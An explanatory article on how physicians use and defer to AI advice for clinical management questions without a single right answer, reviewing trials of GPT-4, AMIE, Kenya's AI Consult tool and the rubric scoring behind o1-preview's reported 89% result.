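# Physician deference to AI advice on clinical questions that have no single correct answer

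## What is a clinical question with no single correct answer?

A clinical question has no single correct answer when competent physicians who know the same facts about the same patient could justify more than one course of action. Examples include whether to remove a slow-growing tumour or watch it, and whether an older patient who often falls should take a blood thinner. Physicians settle these questions by judgement, with help from colleagues, guidelines and reference works. In the past few years they have also begun asking language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary prose, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It is hard to say how much weight a model's reply deserves, because there is no single correct answer to check it against.

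### Diagnosis and management

Diagnostic reasoning is working out what a patient has, and management reasoning is deciding whether to test, treat, refer or wait. Research on diagnosis goes back about a century. Research on management is recent, and much of its vocabulary comes from David Cook, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and his co-authors. *Management reasoning*, a short commentary by Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018), lists five differences between the two, including that management changes over time and that a team carries it out. *Management Reasoning*, by Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), describes a process in which the clinician combines clinical findings, medical knowledge, preferences and circumstances to reach a decision about one patient. The first feature it lists is a choice among several reasonable and defensible solutions. A defensible answer, in this sense, is a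 course of action that a competent physician could justify for this patient on the available facts.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of advice from an OpenAI model, likens diagnosis to classification, often with one right answer, whereas management may have none. A pathologist with a tissue sample can usually tell whether a growth is cancer, but no laboratory test can show whether it was right to wait three months before taking the sample. Even the outcome is a poor guide, because a patient who waited and did well may simply have been lucky. A treatment decision also depends on what the patient wants and what the hospital can offer, while a diagnosis does not, as *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points out. In Stanford's *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI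 chatbots*, Ethan Goh, one of the trial's lead authors, compares diagnosis to finding a destination on a map app, and management to choosing between the back roads, the traffic jam and waiting at home until the roads clear.

Goh and colleagues also give an example that shows how far the right plan can vary. A patient is in hospital for some other reason, and a scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule, a small rounded growth, in the upper lobe of one lung. A nodule that large in that position has a high chance of being cancer. A physician who knows this still has to choose the next step:

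- If the patient is unlikely to come back, an immediate biopsy (taking a sample of the tissue) may be the only chance to find out.
- If the health system can organise an outpatient biopsy and make sure that it happens, scheduling one is reasonable.
- A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might first have a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show how active the tissue is.
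- For someone with a limited life expectancy, repeat imaging may be enough, since a diagnosis of cancer might change nothing.

The nodule is identical in all four cases, and an expert on lung nodules who knew nothing else could not choose between the plans.

Some plans are still wrong. Anyone would consider it a mistake to send a healthy fifty-year-old home with no follow-up, or to perform a biopsy on a patient who had refused one. *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education* lists physical impairment, psychological distress and financial harm among the consequences of management errors. Waiting is also a decision and has its own risks. Many management questions do have a single correct answer. For example, a patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline, whatever the local circumstances.

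### Why a question stays open

A management question can remain open because of weak or conflicting evidence, the patient's preferences, local circumstances, or facts missing from the question. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Evidence is weak when trials are few, disagree, or enrolled people unlike the patient. In one of Goh and colleagues' cases, a 72-year-old develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder surgery. An anticoagulant (a blood thinner) would lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding. The large trials of these drugs mostly enrolled people with an established rhythm disorder, so the physician has to guess how far their results apply to one that surgery may have triggered. Further research could narrow the range of defensible answers, but not before this patient goes home.

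Even exact probabilities would not determine how a particular person should weigh a stroke against a bleed, because that depends on the person's preferences. Physicians sometimes supply those preferences themselves. In *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022), four investigators studied ten short videos of staged consultations and saw physicians assume that effectiveness mattered more to the patient than side effects, or that long-term health mattered more than immediate cost and inconvenience. One physician reflexively chose hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, for a patient with newly discovered hypertension. The set deliberately paired good performances with poor ones, so it illustrates such shortcuts but is little evidence of how common they are. Asking the patient can settle the question for that patient but not for the next one, and some people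 have no firm preference until somebody has explained the options.

The decision also depends on where the patient lives. A scheduled biopsy is a good plan only where someone will call the patient back. Waiting times, insurance cover and the distance to the nearest scanner can all affect the choice. A physician can find out most of this, often with one telephone call, but it is not in textbooks or journals. A language model can take it into account only if someone types it in or connects the model to a system that holds it.

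Finally, a question may be under-specified, meaning that it leaves out facts or patient preferences on which the right decision depends. One of Stanford's examples of a question without a textbook answer is how long before surgery a patient should stop taking a blood thinner. As worded, it omits the drug, the operation, the patient's kidney function and the reason for the prescription. Adding those details narrows the range of sensible answers considerably. Physicians in a hurry are likely to leave such details out. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* describes a clinician typing a brief history into a chatbot to confirm that a management plan is sound.

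More information can settle a question that is open only because facts are missing, and it can usually resolve uncertainty about local circumstances. Gaps in the evidence have to wait for new studies. Differences over values may remain however much is known about the disease, because two physicians can agree on every probability and still make different recommendations. Physicians who read the same case do often disagree. These kinds of questions look alike on the screen. For example, a question that is open because the physician forgot to mention kidney failure reads much like one that is open because nobody knows the answer.

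### How many physicians ask language models

The best recent US figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran from mid-January to early February 2026. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 39% were using AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This is the survey's closest category to asking for advice on management. While 72% used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, that total includes billing codes, visit notes and translation. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

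A smaller survey, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), asked directly about treatment decisions. It questioned staff who look after inpatients at one large academic hospital in August and September 2025. Thirty of the 45 physicians who replied used AI in their clinical work, as did six of the nine nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of those 36 users, 31 consulted it about testing or treatment options, though most did so no more than a quarter of the time. Their usual choice was OpenEvidence, a free service for American medical professionals that answers questions using the medical literature. One hospital cannot represent the whole country, but the survey suggests that physicians who use these tools tend to use them for management decisions.

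OpenEvidence's own records show a similar pattern. In October 2026, JAMA published a study of 952,008 American clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who had sent the service about 271 million questions since January 2024. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where errors are harder to spot. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not check whether the answers were right. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, adds that most published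 evaluations of such tools test diagnosis and examination questions, which are a minor part of what physicians ask.

### How a language model produces advice

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of writing. To answer a question, it computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After this first stage, developers train the model further on human feedback. People rate sample answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they liked more probable. Goh and colleagues suspect that this stage helps explain why physicians who used GPT-4 more often wrote with apparent empathy for patients and colleagues. Recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Some products add retrieval, in which the system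 searches a chosen database and the model bases its reply partly on the results. Bagla and colleagues explain that OpenEvidence works this way, with material from sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

None of these steps guarantees that a confidently worded answer rests on strong evidence. A model can state a guess about anticoagulation as confidently as it states the boiling point of water. Asked about the lung nodule, it may set out all four plans or recommend one without mentioning the other three. Retrieval makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

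Human fluency can mislead in the same way. Cook and colleagues' 2022 paper describes staged consultations, the better of which tended to run smoothly. But in one of the least effective, the physician spoke very fluently, explaining the need for treatment, recommending a single drug, listing its side effects and arranging follow-up before the patient had said a word.

### Reliance, deference and bias

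Reliance is any influence of the AI's advice on the physician's decision, good or bad. A physician relies on the model if they had not thought of a PET scan, see it in the model's reply and conclude that it suits the patient. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German general-practice trainee describes using a model this way, to find diagnoses they might not have considered: “I let myself be inspired, but I don’t let myself be persuaded.”

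Deference means adopting advice because the AI gave it, without weighing the reasons for it. For example, a physician defers if they order a PET scan because the model recommended it and could not say why it is better than a biopsy for this patient. Deference can be reasonable. Physicians defer to radiologists and pharmacists every day, and a source with a good record on a routine matter may deserve the same deference.

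Over-reliance means relying on advice more than its quality or its fit to the patient warrants. Suppose a model recommends a biopsy and the physician books it, but nobody entered in the prompt that the patient has advanced heart failure and a few months to live. The advice may have been excellent for the patient the prompt described. A physician can also over-rely after long thought, by giving the model's reasons more weight than they deserve, so over-reliance and deference are not always the same.

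Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Suppose a drug-checking tool reports no problem with a combination of two drugs, but the chart records a serious bleed the last time the patient took them together. A physician with automation bias prescribes them anyway, assuming the tool would have warned of any danger.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their final answer. A physician who first reads a recommendation for biopsy may then think that repeat imaging needs special justification, or the reverse if imaging is recommended first. A colleague's remark can have the same effect as an AI's answer. Models are also prone to anchoring. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, was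 susceptible to "social anchoring", the influence of other people's opinions.

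## Do physicians manage such cases better with AI advice?

Physicians manage written cases modestly better with AI advice. The largest studies with real patients come from Kenyan clinics, where most of the clinicians are not physicians. Outside reviewers rated treatment in those clinics as better when an AI tool had checked it, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the tool.

### The 2025 management trial

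*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports the main experiment on this question. Between November 2023 and April 2024, Goh and colleagues recruited 92 physicians through mailing lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the University of Virginia. Sixty-seven were attendings, who have finished their training, and 25 were residents still in training. Most practised internal medicine. About a quarter used GPT models every week, and a fifth had used one at most once.

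A random half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary references, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the ordinary references. Everyone had an hour to work through up to five vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. A panel of experts had built them from a podcast series called "Grey Matters" to explore decisions with no clear right answer. Each case arrived in stages, and physicians could not change earlier answers when new information appeared. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers against a rubric agreed by experts. Physicians got credit for every answer the experts thought reasonable and lost no points for wrong ones.

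Unaided physicians earned 35.7% of the available points on average, and AI-assisted physicians earned 43.0%. Goh and colleagues estimated the gain at 6.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, was 2.7 to 10.2 points. Both averages look low, but the rubrics were meant to be exhaustive and had no pass mark. This comparison doesn't establish whether the rubrics measure good management fairly. The scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so if they follow a bell curve, a 6.5-point gain would lift an average set of answers to about the 66th percentile of the unaided group.

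GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. That average comes from only 25 sets of answers, five for each case, so the difference between GPT-4 alone and the AI-assisted physicians could plausibly be anything from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points in the model's. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians improved on GPT-4's advice, made it worse or mostly passed it on. Even GPT-4's 7.3-point lead over the unaided physicians might be due to chance (interval −0.7 to 15.4).

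AI assistance raised scores by 6.2 points on questions that depended on the details of the case. The gain was 3.3 points on questions about management in general, which could be due to chance. A tool that only supplied textbook knowledge would probably have helped more with the general questions.

Plans written with GPT-4 were not clearly safer. One of the senior authors rated the severity and likelihood of harm from each response without knowing which group had written it. Severe potential harm appeared in 7.7% of assisted responses and 7.5% of unaided ones. The reviewer thought harm highly likely in 4.2% of assisted responses and 2.9% of unaided ones, and moderately likely in 8.5% and 11.4%. These are one person's judgements in an exploratory analysis, so the small differences mean little. They are consistent with physicians using GPT-4 to add good points to their plans without removing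 many dangerous ones, which would still raise their scores.

### Better advice or more reflection

After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 spent 119 seconds longer on each case than the unaided group, which averaged eleven and a half minutes. They also finished fewer cases, 178 against 197. Goh and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have served as a useful "time out" to think about the patient. A physician who consults a chatbot has to decide what to ask, read the reply and compare it with their own plan. Each of those steps might prompt them to reconsider the case, even if the advice were worthless.

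Goh and colleagues tried to separate these influences after the fact. When they adjusted for time spent on each case, the gain fell from 6.5 to 5.4 points. Adjusting for answer length reduced it further, to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. They conclude that neither time nor length accounts for the whole benefit.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the adjusted figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4 changed both how long physicians took and how much they wrote. In the case of the 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery, GPT-4 might remind the physician to arrange heart monitoring after discharge. If the physician writes this down, the answer becomes both longer and better, so adjusting for length removes part of a real benefit. Adjusting for time may still leave some of the benefit of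 reflection in the 5.4 points, because a physician can think harder without taking longer.

The trial shows that giving physicians GPT-4 raised their scores, but not whether the gain came from the content of the advice or from reconsidering the case. Goh and colleagues propose that future studies include a third group of physicians, who would have no language model but would be told to pause and consider other factors. If such a group had scored 42% in this trial, most of the gain would have come from reconsidering the case, and a hospital could get it from a checklist. A score near 36% would have pointed to the content of the advice.

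### The diagnostic trial

The same team had already tested GPT-4 on diagnosis, with a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes, again with or without GPT-4. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

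| | Unaided | AI-assisted | GPT-4 alone | Gain from assistance (95% interval) | Change in time per case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 2 points (−4 to 8) | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) |
| Management, 2025 (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it, but giving physicians access to it barely improved their scores. In the management trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about as well as the model alone.

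Goh and colleagues' data count against one possible explanation, that language models are better suited to helping with management than with diagnosis. Their management trial included some diagnostic questions, and assistance raised scores on those by 12.1 points, about twice the gain on management questions (6.1), although the intervals overlap. They had expected models to be better suited to helping with diagnosis, arguing that a model that predicts likely text resembles a physician who recognises a familiar pattern of disease, whereas a management plan depends on the patient's circumstances.

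The physicians in the diagnostic trial still had room to improve. An unaided score of 74% leaves less to gain than one of 36%, but GPT-4 scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain why GPT-4 did so much better alone. The researchers had refined their own prompts, while the physicians had no training in writing them. Everett and colleagues later found that diagnosis improved with a chatbot designed to work with physicians. But prompting doesn't explain the contrast between the diagnosis and management trials very well. The researchers also wrote the prompts for GPT-4 alone in the management trial, and physicians with only basic instruction still matched it. Experience with the model made no clear difference to diagnosis. Physicians who used it more than once a month gained 5 points and the rest lost half a point, but both results are compatible with no effect.

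The time physicians spent may be a better clue to how they used GPT-4. With it, they worked more slowly on the management cases and, if anything, faster on the diagnostic ones. Perhaps they used it to think through open questions in the management trial and to confirm diagnoses they had already made in the diagnostic trial. The published results can't confirm this. The team saved the physicians' conversations with GPT-4, but the paper reports only that all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used it. And in the management trial, the extra time accounted for only about one point of the gain.

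The difference between the gains in the two trials may also be due to chance, so the trials do not establish that GPT-4 helps more with management than with diagnosis. The interval for the diagnostic trial runs from −4 to 8 points, which includes the management trial's 6.5-point gain. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the gains at 4.5 points, with a range of about −3 to 12. The two rubrics also measure different things, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other.

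### What has changed since GPT-4

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and some of these results would not hold for them. The clearest example is GPT-4's score of 43.7% when working alone, since o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, scored 89% on the same cases. The size of the gain from assistance and the harm ratings also depend on how good the advice was.

Using a different model in place of GPT-4 would not change physicians' unaided scores. A study of that model would still need a control group of physicians who pause and reconsider without it, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering.

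Physicians with a better model may well do much better than 43% now, but the diagnostic trial is a reason for caution. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided physicians, but physicians who could consult it scored only 2 points higher. A model that scores 89% on management cases offers more good advice, but physicians could still ignore it.

### AI alone over several visits

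Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a specialised research system, built on Gemini models, that produces management plans by itself. One part chats with the patient and keeps a running summary of the case. A second part searches a library of clinical guidelines, reads about six relevant documents in full, drafts four management plans and merges them into one with references.

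*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. *Nature* published the study in June 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, but the detailed figures here come from the 2025 preprint. Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. Each actor went through a scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 guideline documents. Specialists then rated the management plans without knowing who had written them.

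After the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, against 74% of the physicians'. The gap narrowed at later visits and was no longer statistically significant. AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, compared with 67% to 70% for the physicians. They also followed the guidelines more often at every visit. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests during follow-up, but the difference could be due to chance.

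The specialists and the actors also rated features of management reasoning, including the choice among several defensible options and attention to the patient's preferences. On a typical measure, they rated AMIE higher in 42% of cases, the physician higher in 8%, and the two equally in about half.

The abstract in *Nature* describes AMIE as "non-inferior" to the physicians, which normally means not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The preprint mentions no such margin and describes tests for a difference between AMIE and the physicians. Its results still support the claim that AMIE's plans were at least comparable, because most of the significant differences favoured AMIE.

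The scenarios also suited a system that reads guidelines well. Each was based on two guidelines, with a known diagnosis and a reference treatment plan for every visit. Many included conflicting information or several diseases, but the right treatment was still more clearly defined than it is for the lung nodule. Text chat is also an unfamiliar way for most physicians to see patients. No physician worked with AMIE's advice, so the study can show how good the advice might be but not what a physician would do with it.

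In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients at a primary care clinic talked to AMIE before their appointment. AMIE's management plans were similar in overall quality to the physicians', but the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, possibly because the physicians knew things about their clinic that AMIE did not. The physicians compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and found that they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it on counselling and management. However, in 16 of 60 surveys, the physician reported having had no chance to read the material beforehand.

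### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Clinical officers often work without a senior colleague to consult. Their results may not carry over to physicians, who have longer training and may have less to gain from AI advice.

Unlike a chatbot, Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, so the clinician commits to a plan before seeing any criticism of it. The software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that later models have also surpassed, with a prompt that includes Kenyan guidelines and facts about Penda's clinics. GPT-4o returns a green, yellow or red rating with its reasons. Green means no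 concern, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can leave the plan unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 of these clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to see the tool's alerts. The tool also ran for the other clinicians, but its alerts were hidden from them. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool or the purpose of the study then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

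In the main period of the study, clinicians who saw the alerts made treatment errors 12.7% less often in relative terms (interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and diagnostic errors 16.0% less often (6.9% to 24.2%). In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits and one diagnostic error in every 18. Those figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so many errors remained, or at least many decisions that a reviewer disliked.

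Reviewers who rated the same visit often disagreed about what counted as an error, and their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the result. A more serious worry is that the reviewers saw only the written record, so some visits may have looked better mainly because the notes were fuller. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and the largest improvement was in recorded history-taking.

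Access to the tool made little difference at first. In the opening month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be chance, and clinicians who saw red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who were not shown them. Penda then began coaching, in which respected colleagues explained the tool, managers discussed cases where an alert had helped, and clinicians learned how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues' rates. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Penda had also sped up the software and revised the prompts during the first month, so the improvement cannot be attributed to coaching alone.

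A target for unresolved alerts can reward clinicians for following the alerts as well as for thinking. Following them would have helped on average here, because the alerts tended to match the reviewers' judgements. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment rating, and still found them in 34% of those that ended with a green one.

Visits in the AI group also took longer, with clinicians spending a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group. In follow-up calls about eight days later, which fewer than 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. How patients felt was also a doubtful guide to the quality of treatment, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against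 12.3%). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial with patient outcomes

A second study of AI Consult, this one with Gates Foundation funding, made patient outcomes its main measure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to do so. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

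The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal is probably because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues translate the adjusted result into a range from 13 fewer failures to one more for every 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target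 for a tool that clinicians were free to ignore.

Six Kenyan family physicians assessed records from 2,000 visits and rated decisions more favourably when the tool was used. The odds of a more favourable rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the result for the diagnosis was similar. There was no clear difference in several specific treatment decisions, such as correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents in model fees for each consultation.

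The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their decision to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 284 cases. The trial did not use incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the advice.

Better-rated decisions might not lead to fewer failures for several other reasons. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Better blood pressure control prevents strokes years later, not within two weeks. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, which may have left less room for improvement. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. The reviewers may also have rewarded thorough notes and conventional plans that made little difference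 to patients.

Rare but important benefits are the hardest to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home." A case like this could matter more than hundreds of slightly better prescriptions, but it would barely change a failure rate of 2%. In the trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalized. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

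## What do the scores measure when several answers are defensible?

A score on a management case measures how closely an answer matches what a panel of experts wanted to see. That standard is simple only if the experts agree. When they disagree, researchers have three main ways of scoring answers. A rubric awards points for everything the panel considered reasonable. Script concordance testing gives an answer more credit the more experts chose it. With expert quality ratings, a panel rates every option before any physician chooses one. The choice of method can change how a model compares with physicians. OpenAI's o1-preview scored far above physicians on a rubric but below senior physicians on script concordance.

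### How experts build a rubric

The rubrics in the GPT-4 management trial came from a modified Delphi process. In a Delphi process, experts rate proposed items separately, see how the others rated them and then rate again, until their views settle. Rating separately makes it harder for the most senior person to sway everyone else. Modified versions usually add some discussion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the trial, describe the steps:

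1. For each case, they formed a panel of five: one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field.
2. Over repeated rounds, the panel refined a list of acceptable answers, with points for each.
3. Ten people answered the cases in two pilot groups. Three graders marked their answers separately, then met to agree on how to apply the rubric.
4. In the trial itself, two of the three graders marked each set of answers without knowing who or what had written it. If their totals differed by more than 10%, they discussed the answers and tried to agree.

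The graders agreed on 82% of the 400 sets of answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 overall, though only 0.58 on one of the five cases.

This is good agreement about whether an answer contains the items on the list, but physicians agree much less about what to do. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs in healthcare* (2023), 12 physicians judged whether the models' answers to 66 clinical questions would lead them to the same action as a consultant's report. Their kappa was 0.14. The panel that writes a rubric settles this kind of disagreement before grading starts, and a different panel might settle it differently. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the validity of their rubrics outside the trial.

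Applying a finished rubric also takes some judgement. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts marked 108 model answers about cancer patients, and pairs of them agreed on roughly 69% to 78% of the items, depending on the aspect of care.

### A worked example

The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* contains the full rubric for one case, the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery. On the first day after the operation, her heart monitor picks up three episodes lasting 15 to 20 seconds each. On the fourth day, shortly before she is due to go home, she has a two-hour episode. She has no symptoms on either day. The physician answers four groups of questions, worth 23 points in all.

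Some points are for making a particular choice, such as starting a blood thinner, and the others are for naming tests, reasons or factors to consider. The supplement also includes a physician's answer that scored 21 and another that scored 8. The last column below applies the rubric line by line to the answer that scored 8, and the total matches the published score.

| Question | Points for a particular choice | Points for tests, reasons and factors | Low-scoring answer |
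|---|---|---|---|
| Further tests or treatment on day one | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Whether to start a blood thinner, and why | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Which blood thinner | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Whether to send her home with a heart monitor, which kind and why | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 8 |

The low-scoring physician decided against a blood thinner for now, because of the recent surgery and the short episodes, and planned a heart monitor and an early cardiology appointment. That plan is hard to call wrong when so little of the evidence applies to patients like this one. But the rubric gives two points for starting the drug and none for waiting, so the panel had in effect treated starting it as the right answer.

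However, that choice accounted for only two of the 15 points the physician lost. The physician lost seven more on the reasons for the decision. The rubric gives two points for mentioning the patient's preferences, two for a standard stroke-risk score and up to three for factors such as bleeding risk and the length of the episodes. A physician who refused the drug but named all of these would have earned seven of the nine points for that question. The high-scoring physician recommended the drug, calculated the stroke risk, and asked whether the patient was willing to take it and could afford it.

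Under the rubric, a physician can therefore disagree with the panel and still score quite well by writing a full explanation, but loses more points for a brief answer. A physician who made every choice the panel wanted but gave no reasons would score 7 out of 23, or 30%. One who named every test and factor but made none of those choices would score 70%.

GPT-4's answer, also in the supplement, includes the statement that it is "challenging to make a definitive recommendation" about starting the blood thinner without more information about the patient. It then lists the relevant risk scores and factors but leaves out her preferences. By a rough count, the whole answer earns about 15 points. It also refers to the patient's "CKD stage II", a mild form of chronic kidney disease that appears nowhere in the case. This invented diagnosis does not lower the score, because the rubric has no deductions.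 A physician who copied it into a real patient's notes would introduce an error that could affect later decisions about drug doses.

### The 89% result

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April, gave the same five cases to o1-preview. OpenAI had released this model in September 2024 as one of its first to generate intermediate reasoning before answering. Two physicians marked three of its answers to each case against the trial's rubrics. The median scores were:

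- 89% for o1-preview
- 42% for GPT-4 alone
- 41% for physicians with GPT-4
- 34% for physicians with ordinary references only

After adjusting for differences between cases, o1-preview scored 48 points higher than the unaided physicians (interval 38 to 59) and 41 points higher than GPT-4 (29 to 53). Chance can't explain gaps that large, but it is harder to tell what o1-preview did so much better.

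In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Wei Xing notes that physicians with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone, and suggests that doctors may be deferring to it unconsciously. That is possible, but similar totals are weak evidence for it, because two answers can earn the same score for entirely different content. In the atrial fibrillation case, one answer could earn its points for tests and another for the choice of drug and monitor. To detect deference, researchers would have to compare each physician's answer, item by item, with the advice that physician saw.

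### How much of the gap comes from listing?

The most detailed criticism of the result comes from allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a Substack post whose text also appeared as an online letter at *Science*. allenlimd argues that the rubric rewards listing, using the first question of another of the five cases, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, as an example. The rubric spreads 19 points over 22 items, and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns the same single point as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. There is no penalty for ordering unnecessary tests. A later question, about antibiotics, lists some wrong answers that earn zero, but these don't reduce the total either.

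Allenlimd gives an example from another experiment in the *Science* paper, in which physicians graded plans for diagnostic tests. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four specialties. The graders rated the plan "helpful", which earned it one point out of two. A real patient would have had to undergo those tests, and someone would have had to pay for them.

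The second objection is that the physicians' scores came from the earlier trial. Brodeur and colleagues' graders marked only o1-preview's answers, while different graders had marked the physicians' and GPT-4's answers mixed together, without knowing which was which. If the new graders were more generous, o1-preview benefited. Allenlimd overstates this point by saying that the physicians had worked on different cases. The management cases were identical, but the conditions differed, because the physicians were typing against a time limit and a busy person tends to leave out the obvious.

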